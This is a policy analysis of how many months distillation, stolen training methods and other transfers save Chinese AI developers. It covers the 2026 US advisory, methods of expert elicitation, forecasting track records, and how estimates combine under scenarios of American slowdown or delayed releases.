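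The agencies state the distillation and the shorter timelines as facts, without a probability or a level of confidence. They use "likely" in the summary for a different claim, that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". Under ICD 203, "likely" would mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but it isn't clear that the agencies followed the directive, since CISA is not an intelligence agency and the document is a warning to companies.

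The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development. Scale is weak evidence for this, because the number of tokens a company collects is a poor guide to what it learned.

Some of the dates in the advisory also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out after both, including three, GPT-5 among them, that came out in August 2025 or later. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but that wouldn't explain the three models from after mid-2025. Models released after the original R1 can't have helped DeepSeek build it, so the list can't show how much earlier R1 arrived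 because of distillation.

The agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5 is more specific. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026, about five weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it can only have used the data in the last stages of training, not in pre-training. The data might still have saved Moonshot more than five weeks if producing equally good data without Fable 5 would have taken longer.

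American officials have described the effect of distillation in different ways. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said distillation let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, who warned that the campaigns "threaten to close the gap". On the day the advisory came out, the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the Chinese distil American models and "can never get ahead of us". Andersen's and Bessent's statements are compatible, because distillation could bring a follower close to the leader without putting it ahead. Only Kratsios mentioned cost, and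 none of the three said how many months distillation saves.

### How China and the companies responded

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation the next day as groundless and without legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models extensively. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

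In the longer text published in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry said that distillation helps models learn more efficiently and helps countries close "the development gap". This supports the view that distillation saves time, though the ministry was speaking generally and admitted nothing about particular companies. The foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, instead attributed China's progress to "high-level self-reliance", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

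Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

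## Asking experts, and how well they have forecast

The American advisory on distillation gave no number of months. A government that needs one can use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities or ranges instead of general opinions. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, considers such judgements a valuable addition to other evidence for public decisions. In the slides of a talk, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, he warns against treating them as a cheap substitute for research, but says they help when a decision can't wait for it.

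### Asking for two dates

Suppose a government wants to know how much time China would save by stealing the training method of the best American model on 1 January 2027. The organisers of the elicitation have to fix the capability, the kind of transfer and the help that continues either way. They might put these two questions to each expert:

- China does not obtain the method. In what month will a Chinese company first release a model that matches, on CAISI's private tests, the best American model of 1 January 2027?
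- China obtains the method on 1 January 2027, but not the weights or the training data. In what month will a Chinese company first release such a model?

In both cases distillation, hiring and chip smuggling continue as before, so that every expert removes the same help.

Asking experts for the dates of model releases is better than asking how much the theft "accelerates" China, because people can observe release dates. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that an expert could observe directly. It also found little empirical evidence for almost any choice of method, so parts of the elicitation procedure rest on convention.

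For each date, the organisers ask for the extremes before the best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to adjust it too little. Morgan gives the example of a colleague who estimates that the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive that made him miss a flight, and raises the maximum to 65. On the theft question, an interviewer could likewise ask what might delay a Chinese model beyond the latest month the expert has named.

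The organisers also need a range for the time saved, and they can't get it by subtracting the range for the lag with the stolen method from the range without it. Suppose an expert is unsure whether China will still be able to rent chips abroad. If it can, she expects a lag of nine months without the stolen method and five with it. If it can't, she expects 20 and 12. She therefore thinks the theft saves four or eight months. Subtracting the ends of her two ranges would give anything from three months lost to 15 months saved, because each of those figures compares a lag with rented chips to a lag without them.

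### Exchanging reasons and asking again

Many organisers now follow a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study from natural resource management, each expert first works alone to give a lower, an upper and a best estimate. The experts then see and discuss everybody's answers before each privately answers again, and the organisers combine the second set. In *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, 33 participants from eight countries used a version of the protocol to rank emerging issues in military AI. They scored anonymously in both rounds and did not seek consensus, which protects people from group pressure.

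Discussion among experts matters most when they estimate the date by which the state would have had the technology without the theft. An expert who expects China to spend a year searching for the method may learn from a colleague that a Chinese company has published something similar. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites evidence that sharing information makes forecasts of this kind more accurate.

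Morgan also brings a younger colleague who has just reviewed the literature and has no reputation at stake. If an expert expected a stolen recipe to save years, that colleague could mention that Meta needed 23 months to copy GPT-3 even with the published paper. The expert may have forgotten this or have a good reason to discount it.

Morgan wants experts from every major school of thought rather than a representative sample. Here that would mean the analysts at IFP, engineers who have trained large models, and sceptics such as Nathan Lambert. Employees of American AI companies know the methods best, but their employers benefit from a high estimate.

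### Combining three answers

Suppose that three experts answer both questions, and the organisers convert the dates into months behind the United States.

| Expert | Lag without the transfer | Lag with the transfer | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| C | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Median | 14 | 9 | 7 |

The difference between the two median lags is five months, but the median of the three savings is seven. Seven months is the right answer, because the five comes from subtracting B's lag with the transfer from A's lag without it, and neither expert gave both of those estimates. Organisers should therefore work out each expert's saving first and then combine the savings. If they publish only the two median dates, readers will subtract them and get five months.

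Averages don't have this problem, because the difference of the averages and the average of the differences are both 6.7 months. But one extreme answer can move an average a long way. If C had put the lag without the transfer at 48 months, the average saving would be 14.7 months and the median would still be seven.

In the table, A and C both think the theft would halve China's lag, and they differ only on how long the lag would otherwise be. B thinks the method is worth very little. Benchmark data could settle much of the disagreement between A and C in a second round of discussion, but B probably has a different theory of how Chinese companies make progress.

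Morgan would rather show all three answers than combine them. He argues that when experts use very different theories, a combined distribution may represent nobody's judgement, and he would never feed one into a non-linear model. The median in the example, seven months, is A's answer. Without A, the median would have been 6.5 months, which is far from both B's and C's answers. A government choosing one security budget may still need a single number, but it should know that the experts gave 1, 7 and 12 months.

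### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method, usually called the Classical Model, that gives better judges more influence. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that it guided decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and that other studies used it for aviation safety and public health. Experts give ranges for the questions that matter and for test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. Hanea and Nane write in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that an expert's weight depends on two scores, one for calibration and one for how informative the ranges are.

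To get the calibration score, the organisers ask for three values per test question: one that the expert thinks the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, one with a 50 per cent chance and one with a 95 per cent chance. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. The distance between an expert's record and these shares is

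d = 2 × N × the sum over the bins of s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of test questions, s the share of true values that fell in a bin and p the share that should have. The calibration score is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. The table gives two invented experts who answered ten test questions each.

| | Lowest bin | Second bin | Third bin | Highest bin | d | Calibration score |
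|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Expert D | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Expert E | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 6.2 | 0.10 |

E gave narrower ranges, and the true value fell outside four of the ten. If those narrower ranges earn E twice D's information score, the weights are in the ratio 0.83 × 1 to 0.10 × 2, or about 80 to 20. If D then sees a 70 per cent chance that the theft saves more than six months and E sees 10 per cent, the weighted probability is 58 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a simple average. The method can also give a badly calibrated expert no weight.

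In 32 of 33 professional studies, weighting experts by their performance on test questions beat weighting them equally. This was a lenient check, because researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. The advantage was smaller on questions they held back when setting the weights.

The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one, and good ones are scarce here. An expert could correctly answer how many months passed between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model that beat it, for example, and still have no idea how much of the gap copying had closed. *Expert Elicitation*, a review of the Classical Model, explains that this problem is general because people turn to experts when other data do not exist, which leaves little to check the experts against.

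### Morgan's cautions

Morgan's most basic warning is that a topic may have knowledgeable people but no one who can predict it. He argues that the further a question moves from natural science towards individual and social behaviour, the more one should doubt that predictive expertise exists. Estimating how much time a state saves by stealing or copying technology falls somewhere in between. How much computing power a training method saves is close to an engineering question, but how fast a foreign state starts using the method depends on budgets, rivalries and the decisions of a few officials.

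He also insists that experts give numerical probabilities. Among members of a scientific advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency, the lowest probability that counted as "likely" varied by a factor of about 10,000.

Experts are also overconfident. Across 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, people gave ranges that should have missed the true answer 2 per cent of the time, but missed it far more often. Physicists were similarly overconfident about the speed of light. For over two decades, the uncertainty ranges around its recommended value did not include the value accepted today. If an expert estimates that a theft would speed up a programme by five to seven months, the organiser should therefore ask the expert to describe circumstances in which the answer would be two months, or 15.

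### What experts have published so far

Nobody appears to have published a formal expert elicitation of how much time stolen weights or algorithms would save. The closest is RAND's May 2025 workshop on algorithmic secrets, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recruited 20 specialists. The specialists answered yes or no to whether attackers of a given strength could use each route of theft. The researchers converted the answers to a five-point scale, but did not ask how valuable a successful theft would be. Romeo Dean polled security professionals on whether a state would steal a model, but also did not ask how much time that would save.

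Such an exercise is feasible, because a similar one has been done on a related question. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour workshop that forecast how likely a project led by the American government was to build the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The central forecast was 34 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 11 to 61 per cent.

Only a handful of individual judgements exist on time saved, and Saif Khan's is the best known. He said in the Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper puts the gap at three to six months, so his remark would mean that distillation saves almost three to almost six months. The article gives no method, and by "could" he may have meant an upper limit.

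| Who | Help removed | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saif Khan | Distillation | Almost 3 to almost 6 |
| Institute for Progress | Distillation | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | Everything China gains by following closely | About 7 |
| Ben Cottier | Knowledge of GPT-3, for two companies | 6, from 1 to 18 |

The figures agree less than they appear to. ChinaTalk's estimate starts from IFP's number, and Cottier's figure is for two American-owned laboratories that learned from a publication. ChinaTalk notes that other estimates fall near IFP's but vary quite a lot. Astral Codex Ten's figures imply a saving of about three years, although that includes smuggled chips.

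Other specialists have judged the effect of distillation without putting a number on it. CNAS (2026) judges that companies that distil make faster and larger gains than they would alone. Toner (2026) told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but that several other factors matter at least as much, including genuine innovation by Chinese scientists. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, thinks distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

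Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that views differ widely and that people rarely justify them with numbers. The lack of numbers is the more serious problem, because two people who disagree in words may have the same number of months in mind. Toner and IFP, for instance, could both be right, since distillation could save six months and better algorithms and foreign chips could each save as much.

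### How well forecasters have predicted AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, has regularly surveyed the same panel of AI specialists since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and together wrote over 460,000 words explaining their forecasts. The panel also includes superforecasters, who earned that title by making unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics.

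In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest software task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured in doublings, nearly nine tenths of the progress that the median expert had expected over eight months had appeared within 18 days.

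The miss is less dramatic than it looks, because Anthropic had announced the model two weeks before the survey opened and only METR's measurement was still to come. But an expert who followed the news could have allowed for the new model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

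An older tournament supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the institute asked domain experts and superforecasters how accurate AI models would be by June 2025 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in September 2025 that the experts had assigned probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent to the results that occurred, while the superforecasters had assigned only 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. By 2026 the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on some questions. For example, they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

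People who expect rapid progress have instead overestimated it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the project's own scenario with what happened and finds that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

| Forecast for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | 85% | 74.5% |
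| Best score on the same test by the end of 2025 (AI Digest survey) | 88% | 81% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue (*AI 2027*) | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top American company over its American rivals (*AI 2027*) | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the project averaged its predictions. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so it averaged within categories first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent.

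The forecast in the last row of the table is the most closely related to time saved, and it was too high. One reader objected that no company really leads, because each is ahead in different skills. The scenario was more accurate about China's lag.

Forecast dates for more distant goals have moved a great deal. AI Impacts, a research project, surveys people who publish at the main AI conferences. In 2022 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later, 2,778 researchers put that date at 2047. The 2023 survey also asked a similar question, when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the even-chance date was 2116. This 69-year difference is a strong reason to test how questions are worded before relying on experts' answers.

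The AI Futures Project's own dates moved later during 2025 and, as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports, slightly earlier again by August 2026.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it has made since 2018. The predictions have no probabilities attached, so the record can't show whether its writers are well calibrated. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays, marks three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as undecided. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade. That error weakens his claim that secrets could put America years ahead, because one would expect competitive open models if the secrets spread quickly.

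### Why a good record says little about time saved

A forecaster's track record is based on what actually happens, so it doesn't test estimates of how long a programme would have taken without stolen technology. Suppose two analysts know that a Chinese company has stolen a method, and both correctly predict that the company will match a certain American model in November 2026. One thinks the company would otherwise have needed until January 2027, and the other thinks until November 2027. Their records are identical, but one estimates that the theft saved two months and the other estimates twelve.

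Predicting the November date mostly requires spotting trends in benchmark scores, which already reflect whatever the company copies. Predicting the other date requires a theory of why the company advances as fast as it does. Canadian intelligence analysts have been well calibrated on ordinary political questions, but such calibration is no evidence that a forecaster has the right theory.

METR ran a trial, cited by the AI Futures Project, that directly measured how long programming tasks take with and without AI. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own tasks, and METR chose at random which ones they could do with the AI tools of early 2025. The programmers expected the tools to save them 24 per cent of their time, and machine-learning experts expected 38 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with the tools. Afterwards the programmers still believed they had saved 20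 per cent. They had done the work themselves but misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. Newer tools may well save time, but that doesn't make such guesses more reliable.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the views of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters, who thought recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Most of the experts had also expected AI to cross one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so by early 2025. That forecast could be checked against what happened, but there is no comparable way to check the estimated increase in epidemic risk.

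A poor forecasting record still counts against an expert, because somebody who misjudges how fast China is moving with foreign help probably also misjudges how fast it would move without it. Organisers can use these records to exclude people, but shouldn't use them to rank the rest.

### Questions that could test the experts

If the organisers of an elicitation ask early enough, they can usually check one of the two dates that experts give. When the theft happens, they can check the forecast that assumes the transfer, and when it doesn't, they can check the forecast without it. If somebody had asked in July 2026 how far China would fall behind once American companies restricted distillation, the answers could now be tested, although the chip rules changed at the same time, which would make the result harder to interpret.

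Organisers can also break the problem into smaller questions with clear answers. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried this with Foretell, a forecasting site with about 1,000 members. CSET's *Future Indices* starts from three scenarios for relations between America and China over five years. The centre then chose measurable signs of each scenario, such as the volume of trade between the two countries and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants, as Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) explains. For time saved, the questions might look like these:

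| Question | What the answer would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| How many months after an American company announces its next major training method will a Chinese company release a model that uses it? | How soon a state would have found a stolen method anyway |
| How many weeks after an American company releases an open-weight model with a new design will a Chinese cloud company run it at full speed on Huawei's chips? | The delay before stolen weights become useful |
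| A laboratory trains the same small model with and without a stronger model's answers. How much more computing power will the run without them need to reach the same score? | The efficiency gain from distillation |
| Will ByteDance, which has forbidden distillation, lose less ground in 2027 than DeepSeek and Zhipu? | The effect of losing distillation |

The experiment with a small model is the most useful of these, because it is the only one in which experts predict a difference and then see it. It would also be far cheaper than the same comparison on a leading model. The result might not carry over to large models, but an organiser could run a dozen such experiments across different model sizes and skills. These could serve as the test questions in Cooke's method, with the most weight given to the experts who predicted the differences best.

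## Combining the estimates and their uncertainties

Most estimates of time saved cover one kind of transfer, but a state may distil, hire, buy data and steal all at once. A government that wants to know the total time saved has to combine the separate estimates. Adding up the months usually gives too high a figure.

### Overlap between kinds of transfer

The time saved by two transfers adds up in full only if each provides something the other doesn't. Suppose a state gains a factor of 4 in effective compute from distillation and a factor of 2 from stolen algorithms. The combined factor of 8 saves 9.2 months at fifteenfold growth a year, 6.1 from distillation and 3.1 from the algorithms. But some of the stolen algorithms may be more efficient ways to produce training data that the state already gets by distilling. If half of the 3.1 months duplicates the saving from distillation, the total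 is 7.7 months.

Ignoring overlap overstates the total saving by at most 3.1 months here, because distillation alone saves 6.1. The error can be larger when an analyst adds up many small channels. Besides distillation, ChinaTalk lists several, including second-hand training data and ideas that spread from house parties in San Francisco. Three such channels with a factor of 2 each save 9.2 months if each brings a different method, but only 3.1 if all three bring the same one.

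Delays can overlap as well, depending on which stage of the work they affect. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes the analyst Kyle Chan, who expects curbs on distillation to slow the smaller updates between big releases and curbs on rented chips to slow the pre-training of flagship models. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now roughly six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. If Moonshot also needed two more months to collect training data, it could do that while it waited for chips, so the total delay would be no greater than the longer of the two.

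An analyst can check the total against the two countries' computing power. At fifteenfold growth a year, a 16-fold American advantage in computing power equals a lead of 12.3 months. If China trails by seven months and foreign help has saved it 7.7, it would trail by 14.7 months without that help, about 2.4 months more than the gap in computing power explains. Either the 7.7-month estimate is too high or China has some other disadvantage that accounts for the difference. That disadvantage could be staff, since DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian.

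### From corner cases to a simulation

The quickest way to show how uncertainty in the efficiency gain and the growth rate affects the estimate is to calculate the extremes. A gain of 1.5 with fiftyfold growth a year saves 1.2 months, and a gain of 10 with tenfold growth saves 12 months. That range is too wide to be of much use for setting a security budget, and it overstates the uncertainty, because reaching either end requires one input to be extremely high while the other is extremely low.

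A simulation draws a gain and a growth rate at random, calculates the months saved, and repeats this thousands of times. The table assumes a 90 per cent chance that the gain lies between 1.5 and 10, and the same chance that growth lies between 10 and 50 a year. It also assumes that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve.

| What varies | Low end of the 90% interval | Median | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
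| Both inputs | 1.5 months | 5.2 months | 9.7 months |
| Only the gain (growth fixed at 22-fold) | 1.6 months | 5.2 months | 8.9 months |
| Only the growth rate (gain fixed at 3.9) | 4.2 months | 5.2 months | 7.1 months |

Half of the draws fall between 3.7 and 6.9 months, and only about one in a hundred exceeds 12.

The gain matters far more than the growth rate. The formula uses the logarithms of both, and the logarithm of the gain is almost six times as large at 10 as at 1.5, while the logarithm of the growth rate is only 1.7 times as large at 50 as at 10. An analyst with time for one more investigation should therefore find out what the stolen method does rather than refine the growth rate.

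A simulation can be worse than the corner cases if it draws related inputs separately. Suppose the analyst knows only that a thief took about a year's worth of the leader's algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year. If algorithms improve twofold a year and training compute grows fivefold, the gain from the theft is twofold, total growth is tenfold a year and the theft saves 3.6 months. If algorithms improve fiftyfold, the gain is fiftyfold, total growth is 250-fold and the theft saves 8.5 months. A simulation that draws the gain and the growth rate separately will sometimes combine a fiftyfold gain with tenfold growth and report 20.4 months, which would require algorithms to improve both fiftyfold and twofold in the same year. The simulation should draw the rate of algorithmic progress once and derive both inputs from it.

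The simulation should also cap the time saved at how long the state would have taken to learn the secret anyway. If the owner would have published the method four months after the theft, this cap applies in 70 per cent of the draws behind the table, and the median saving falls from 5.2 months to four. The publication date then matters more than the gain or the growth rate.

### What the ranges leave out

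A simulation covers only the thefts the analyst knows about. If undetected thefts had raised a state's effective compute by a fifth each year for three years, they would have saved it about 2.4 months at a growth rate of fifteenfold a year, and the analyst would have credited those months to the state's own engineers. Widening the range for the known thefts doesn't correct this error, because the missing months come from other thefts.

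Some thefts replace work that the state would have done anyway. If ten engineers need four months to develop a method while their company waits four months for a new data centre, stealing the method saves 40 engineer-months but does not make the next model arrive any sooner. The engineers could spend the time on other work, but an outsider rarely knows whether they did.

The victim may not know what has already leaked. A company that discovers a theft can list the stolen files, but not what its former employees have told their new colleagues. Some of the stolen secrets may have reached the thief months earlier by another route, in which case stealing them again saved no time.

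### ByteDance's ban on distillation

Copying may also weaken a state's own research, so a transfer that saves time now could slow its programme later. The best-known sign that a Chinese company worries about this is ByteDance's reported ban on distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites two explanations for the ban. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, thought copying would hardly take the company past its rivals. Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller* repeats the second explanation but credits it to Chinese media, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

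The ban is weaker evidence than it looks. ByteDance had already prohibited the distillation of closed models in 2023, after distilling OpenAI's models, so Zhang may have given up little. ByteDance can also afford to produce its own training data, and a start-up may not be able to.

Other Chinese developers share the concern. In July 2024 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said that China would always be a follower unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. But a source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT. If so, the American example caused DeepSeek's language research rather than displacing it, and some of that research, such as a more efficient attention mechanism, was original.

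As a rough calculation, if distilling saves a state 6.1 months, but a loss of originality then slows its growth in effective compute from fifteenfold to twelvefold a year, the state would need 13.1 months to make what used to be a year's progress. It would lose about a month a year, which would cancel the saving after about six years. If growth fell to tenfold, the saving would be gone in about three years. Nobody has measured such a slowdown, and it might not show while the state can still copy.

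### A follower can copy only what exists

The Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If that is right, the time a transfer saves depends on how fast the leading country is advancing, so an estimate made during rapid progress will be wrong once that progress slows.

In support of this view, the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's constant lag of a few months fits a cycle of distilling and releasing better than it fits independent invention. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* describes a similar cycle without distillation, in which exclusive access ends and the follower buys what it needs and then trains.

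But a steady lag doesn't prove that the lagging country depends on the leader. Two countries whose effective compute grows at the same rate stay the same number of months apart even if neither learns anything from the other. The lag hasn't been very steady either, since Epoch AI's figures range from 4 to 14 months.

### If the leader slows down

People who fear that China would overtake a slower America sometimes also say that China's progress comes from copying American models. mtslive's *America First* notes that these views seem to be in tension, because if China relies on copying, slowing American models alone might slow progress everywhere. In December 2026, ChinaTalk examined this possibility for two policies: limits on what American companies may use to build models, and longer delays before they release them.

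Under the first policy, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. This is partly because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous step's computing power, so giving up a large share of that power shrinks the lead by less than one might expect. The table calculates the loss from the Institute for Progress's figures of a 16-fold American advantage in computing power, worth 13 months, half of which distillation recovers.

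| Computing power American companies keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying recovers half of it | Lead if copying is always worth a factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13.0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.7 months | 4.9 months | 3.2 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | None |

The last two columns give the same result today, so present data can't show which is right. If copying always recovers half of the lead, American companies could give up three quarters of their computing power and still be three months ahead, but if copying provides a fixed multiplier, the same cut would eliminate their lead. The second assumption must fail at some point, because a small lead leaves little to copy. The real lead after a cut would therefore probably lie between the two columns, which supports ChinaTalk's conclusion if the 16-fold advantage is right.

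In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. But in a passage that Qian quotes, he warns that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because after that the Chinese projects that haven't slowed down "will pull ahead". A lead of seven months would therefore allow less than one extra year.

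His limit is right if Chinese companies would keep their present speed whatever the Americans did. If American companies stopped completely, the Chinese would match their last models after about seven months and then take the lead. But if Chinese companies have relied on copying to get further than they could by themselves, they would match those models only once their own research reached the same level. On ChinaTalk's estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without American help, the Americans could stop for that long without losing the lead.

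Amodei doesn't propose a complete stop. If American companies worked at half speed, the Chinese would overtake them after 14 months under the first assumption and after about 27 under the second. Two years at half speed would provide the extra year that Amodei wants, but the Americans would still be ahead only under the second assumption, and only by a month or two. They couldn't gain an extra two years and stay ahead under either assumption.

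Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how quickly Chinese companies could switch from copying to inventing. Zhang's reported remark supports the longer estimate, and DeepSeek's original work on efficiency supports the shorter one. But most safety rules would cost far less than a slowdown of this kind. Astral Codex Ten calls requirements to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test models for dangerous abilities relatively cheap.

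Amodei would also widen the lead first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he backs chip controls, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation. Stopping distillation would lengthen the lead, but Chinese companies' progress would then no longer depend on the American pace, because they would already be working alone. On ChinaTalk's figures, the Americans would have about 13 to 14 months to use whether or not the copying stopped, so ending it adds time only if Chinese companies would otherwise have kept up their speed without a leader to follow. Better chip controls would add time in both cases. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

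### If the leader delays its releases

ChinaTalk expects the second policy, longer testing before release, to preserve the true American lead and perhaps widen it. American companies would keep building at the same speed, and Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to learn from.

The table follows one American model that its developer finishes in January 2027. It assumes a lag of seven months after release, and it uses ChinaTalk's guess that developers already hold models back for about two months.

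| Policy | Release | Equally good Chinese model | Months after release | Months after completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | March 2027 | October 2027 | 7 | 9 |
| Six months' extra delay, if the Chinese can't advance without the released model | September 2027 | April 2028 | 7 | 15 |
| Six months' extra delay, if the Chinese don't need the released model | September 2027 | October 2027 | 1 | 9 |

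ChinaTalk estimates that copying is worth about six months, and the delay removes about six months of models to copy, which suggests a result near the middle row. In the last row, the true lead is still nine months, but anyone who compares release dates would conclude that China had almost caught up.

The analysis assumes that Chinese companies learn mainly from released models. Delaying a release doesn't stop them from learning through spies or departing staff, and it makes stolen weights more valuable. A thief who got a copy running three months after the model was finished would have it in April 2027. That is a month after everyone else under the ordinary policy, but five months before them under the delay. American companies would also lose some of the revenue that pays for their chips. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies would not necessarily gain those sales, but that conclusion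 depends on the delay not slowing American research much.

### When AI speeds up AI research

A lag of a few months matters more when models help to build their successors. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a follower seven months behind has models that can handle tasks about 30 per cent as long as the leader's can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the figure would be about 9 per cent.

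Faster progress also reduces the number of months a transfer saves. A method that multiplies effective compute by 4 saves 6.1 months when effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, but only 3.1 months if the pace of progress doubles, though each month then contains twice as much progress. An estimate of time saved should therefore also give the efficiency gain behind it, since readers can't tell from the months alone whether a theft has become less valuable.

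A small lead can also grow by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in computing power leads to an advantage in algorithms, and that this feedback loop strengthens as models do more of the research. Anthropic's claim that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months depends largely on this argument. Anthropic cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At the Institute for Progress's growth rate, that equals a lead of about 11 months, and a lead of 24 months would require about 170 times as much computing power.

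Transfers could weaken this loop. CNAS warns that Chinese companies lock in gains with each generation of American models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up research. MiniMax already claims that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. AI Under Heaven suggests that China would never need to copy again if it could distil a model able to improve itself. That seems too strong, since such a model would still need chips to run its experiments.

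Amodei's worry also carries the most weight in this case. Imagine that a new American model could double the speed of research, but that American companies agree not to use it that way. Chinese companies match the model seven months later and do use it. Working at twice the American speed, they close the seven-month gap in another seven months and take the lead 14 months after the agreement. If their shortage of chips limits the speed-up to 1.3 times, overtaking takes about 30 months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent models from fully taking over the work of improving themselves, and wants the United States to keep its export controls. In this example, the controls would more than double how long American companies could observe such a limit without losing their lead.
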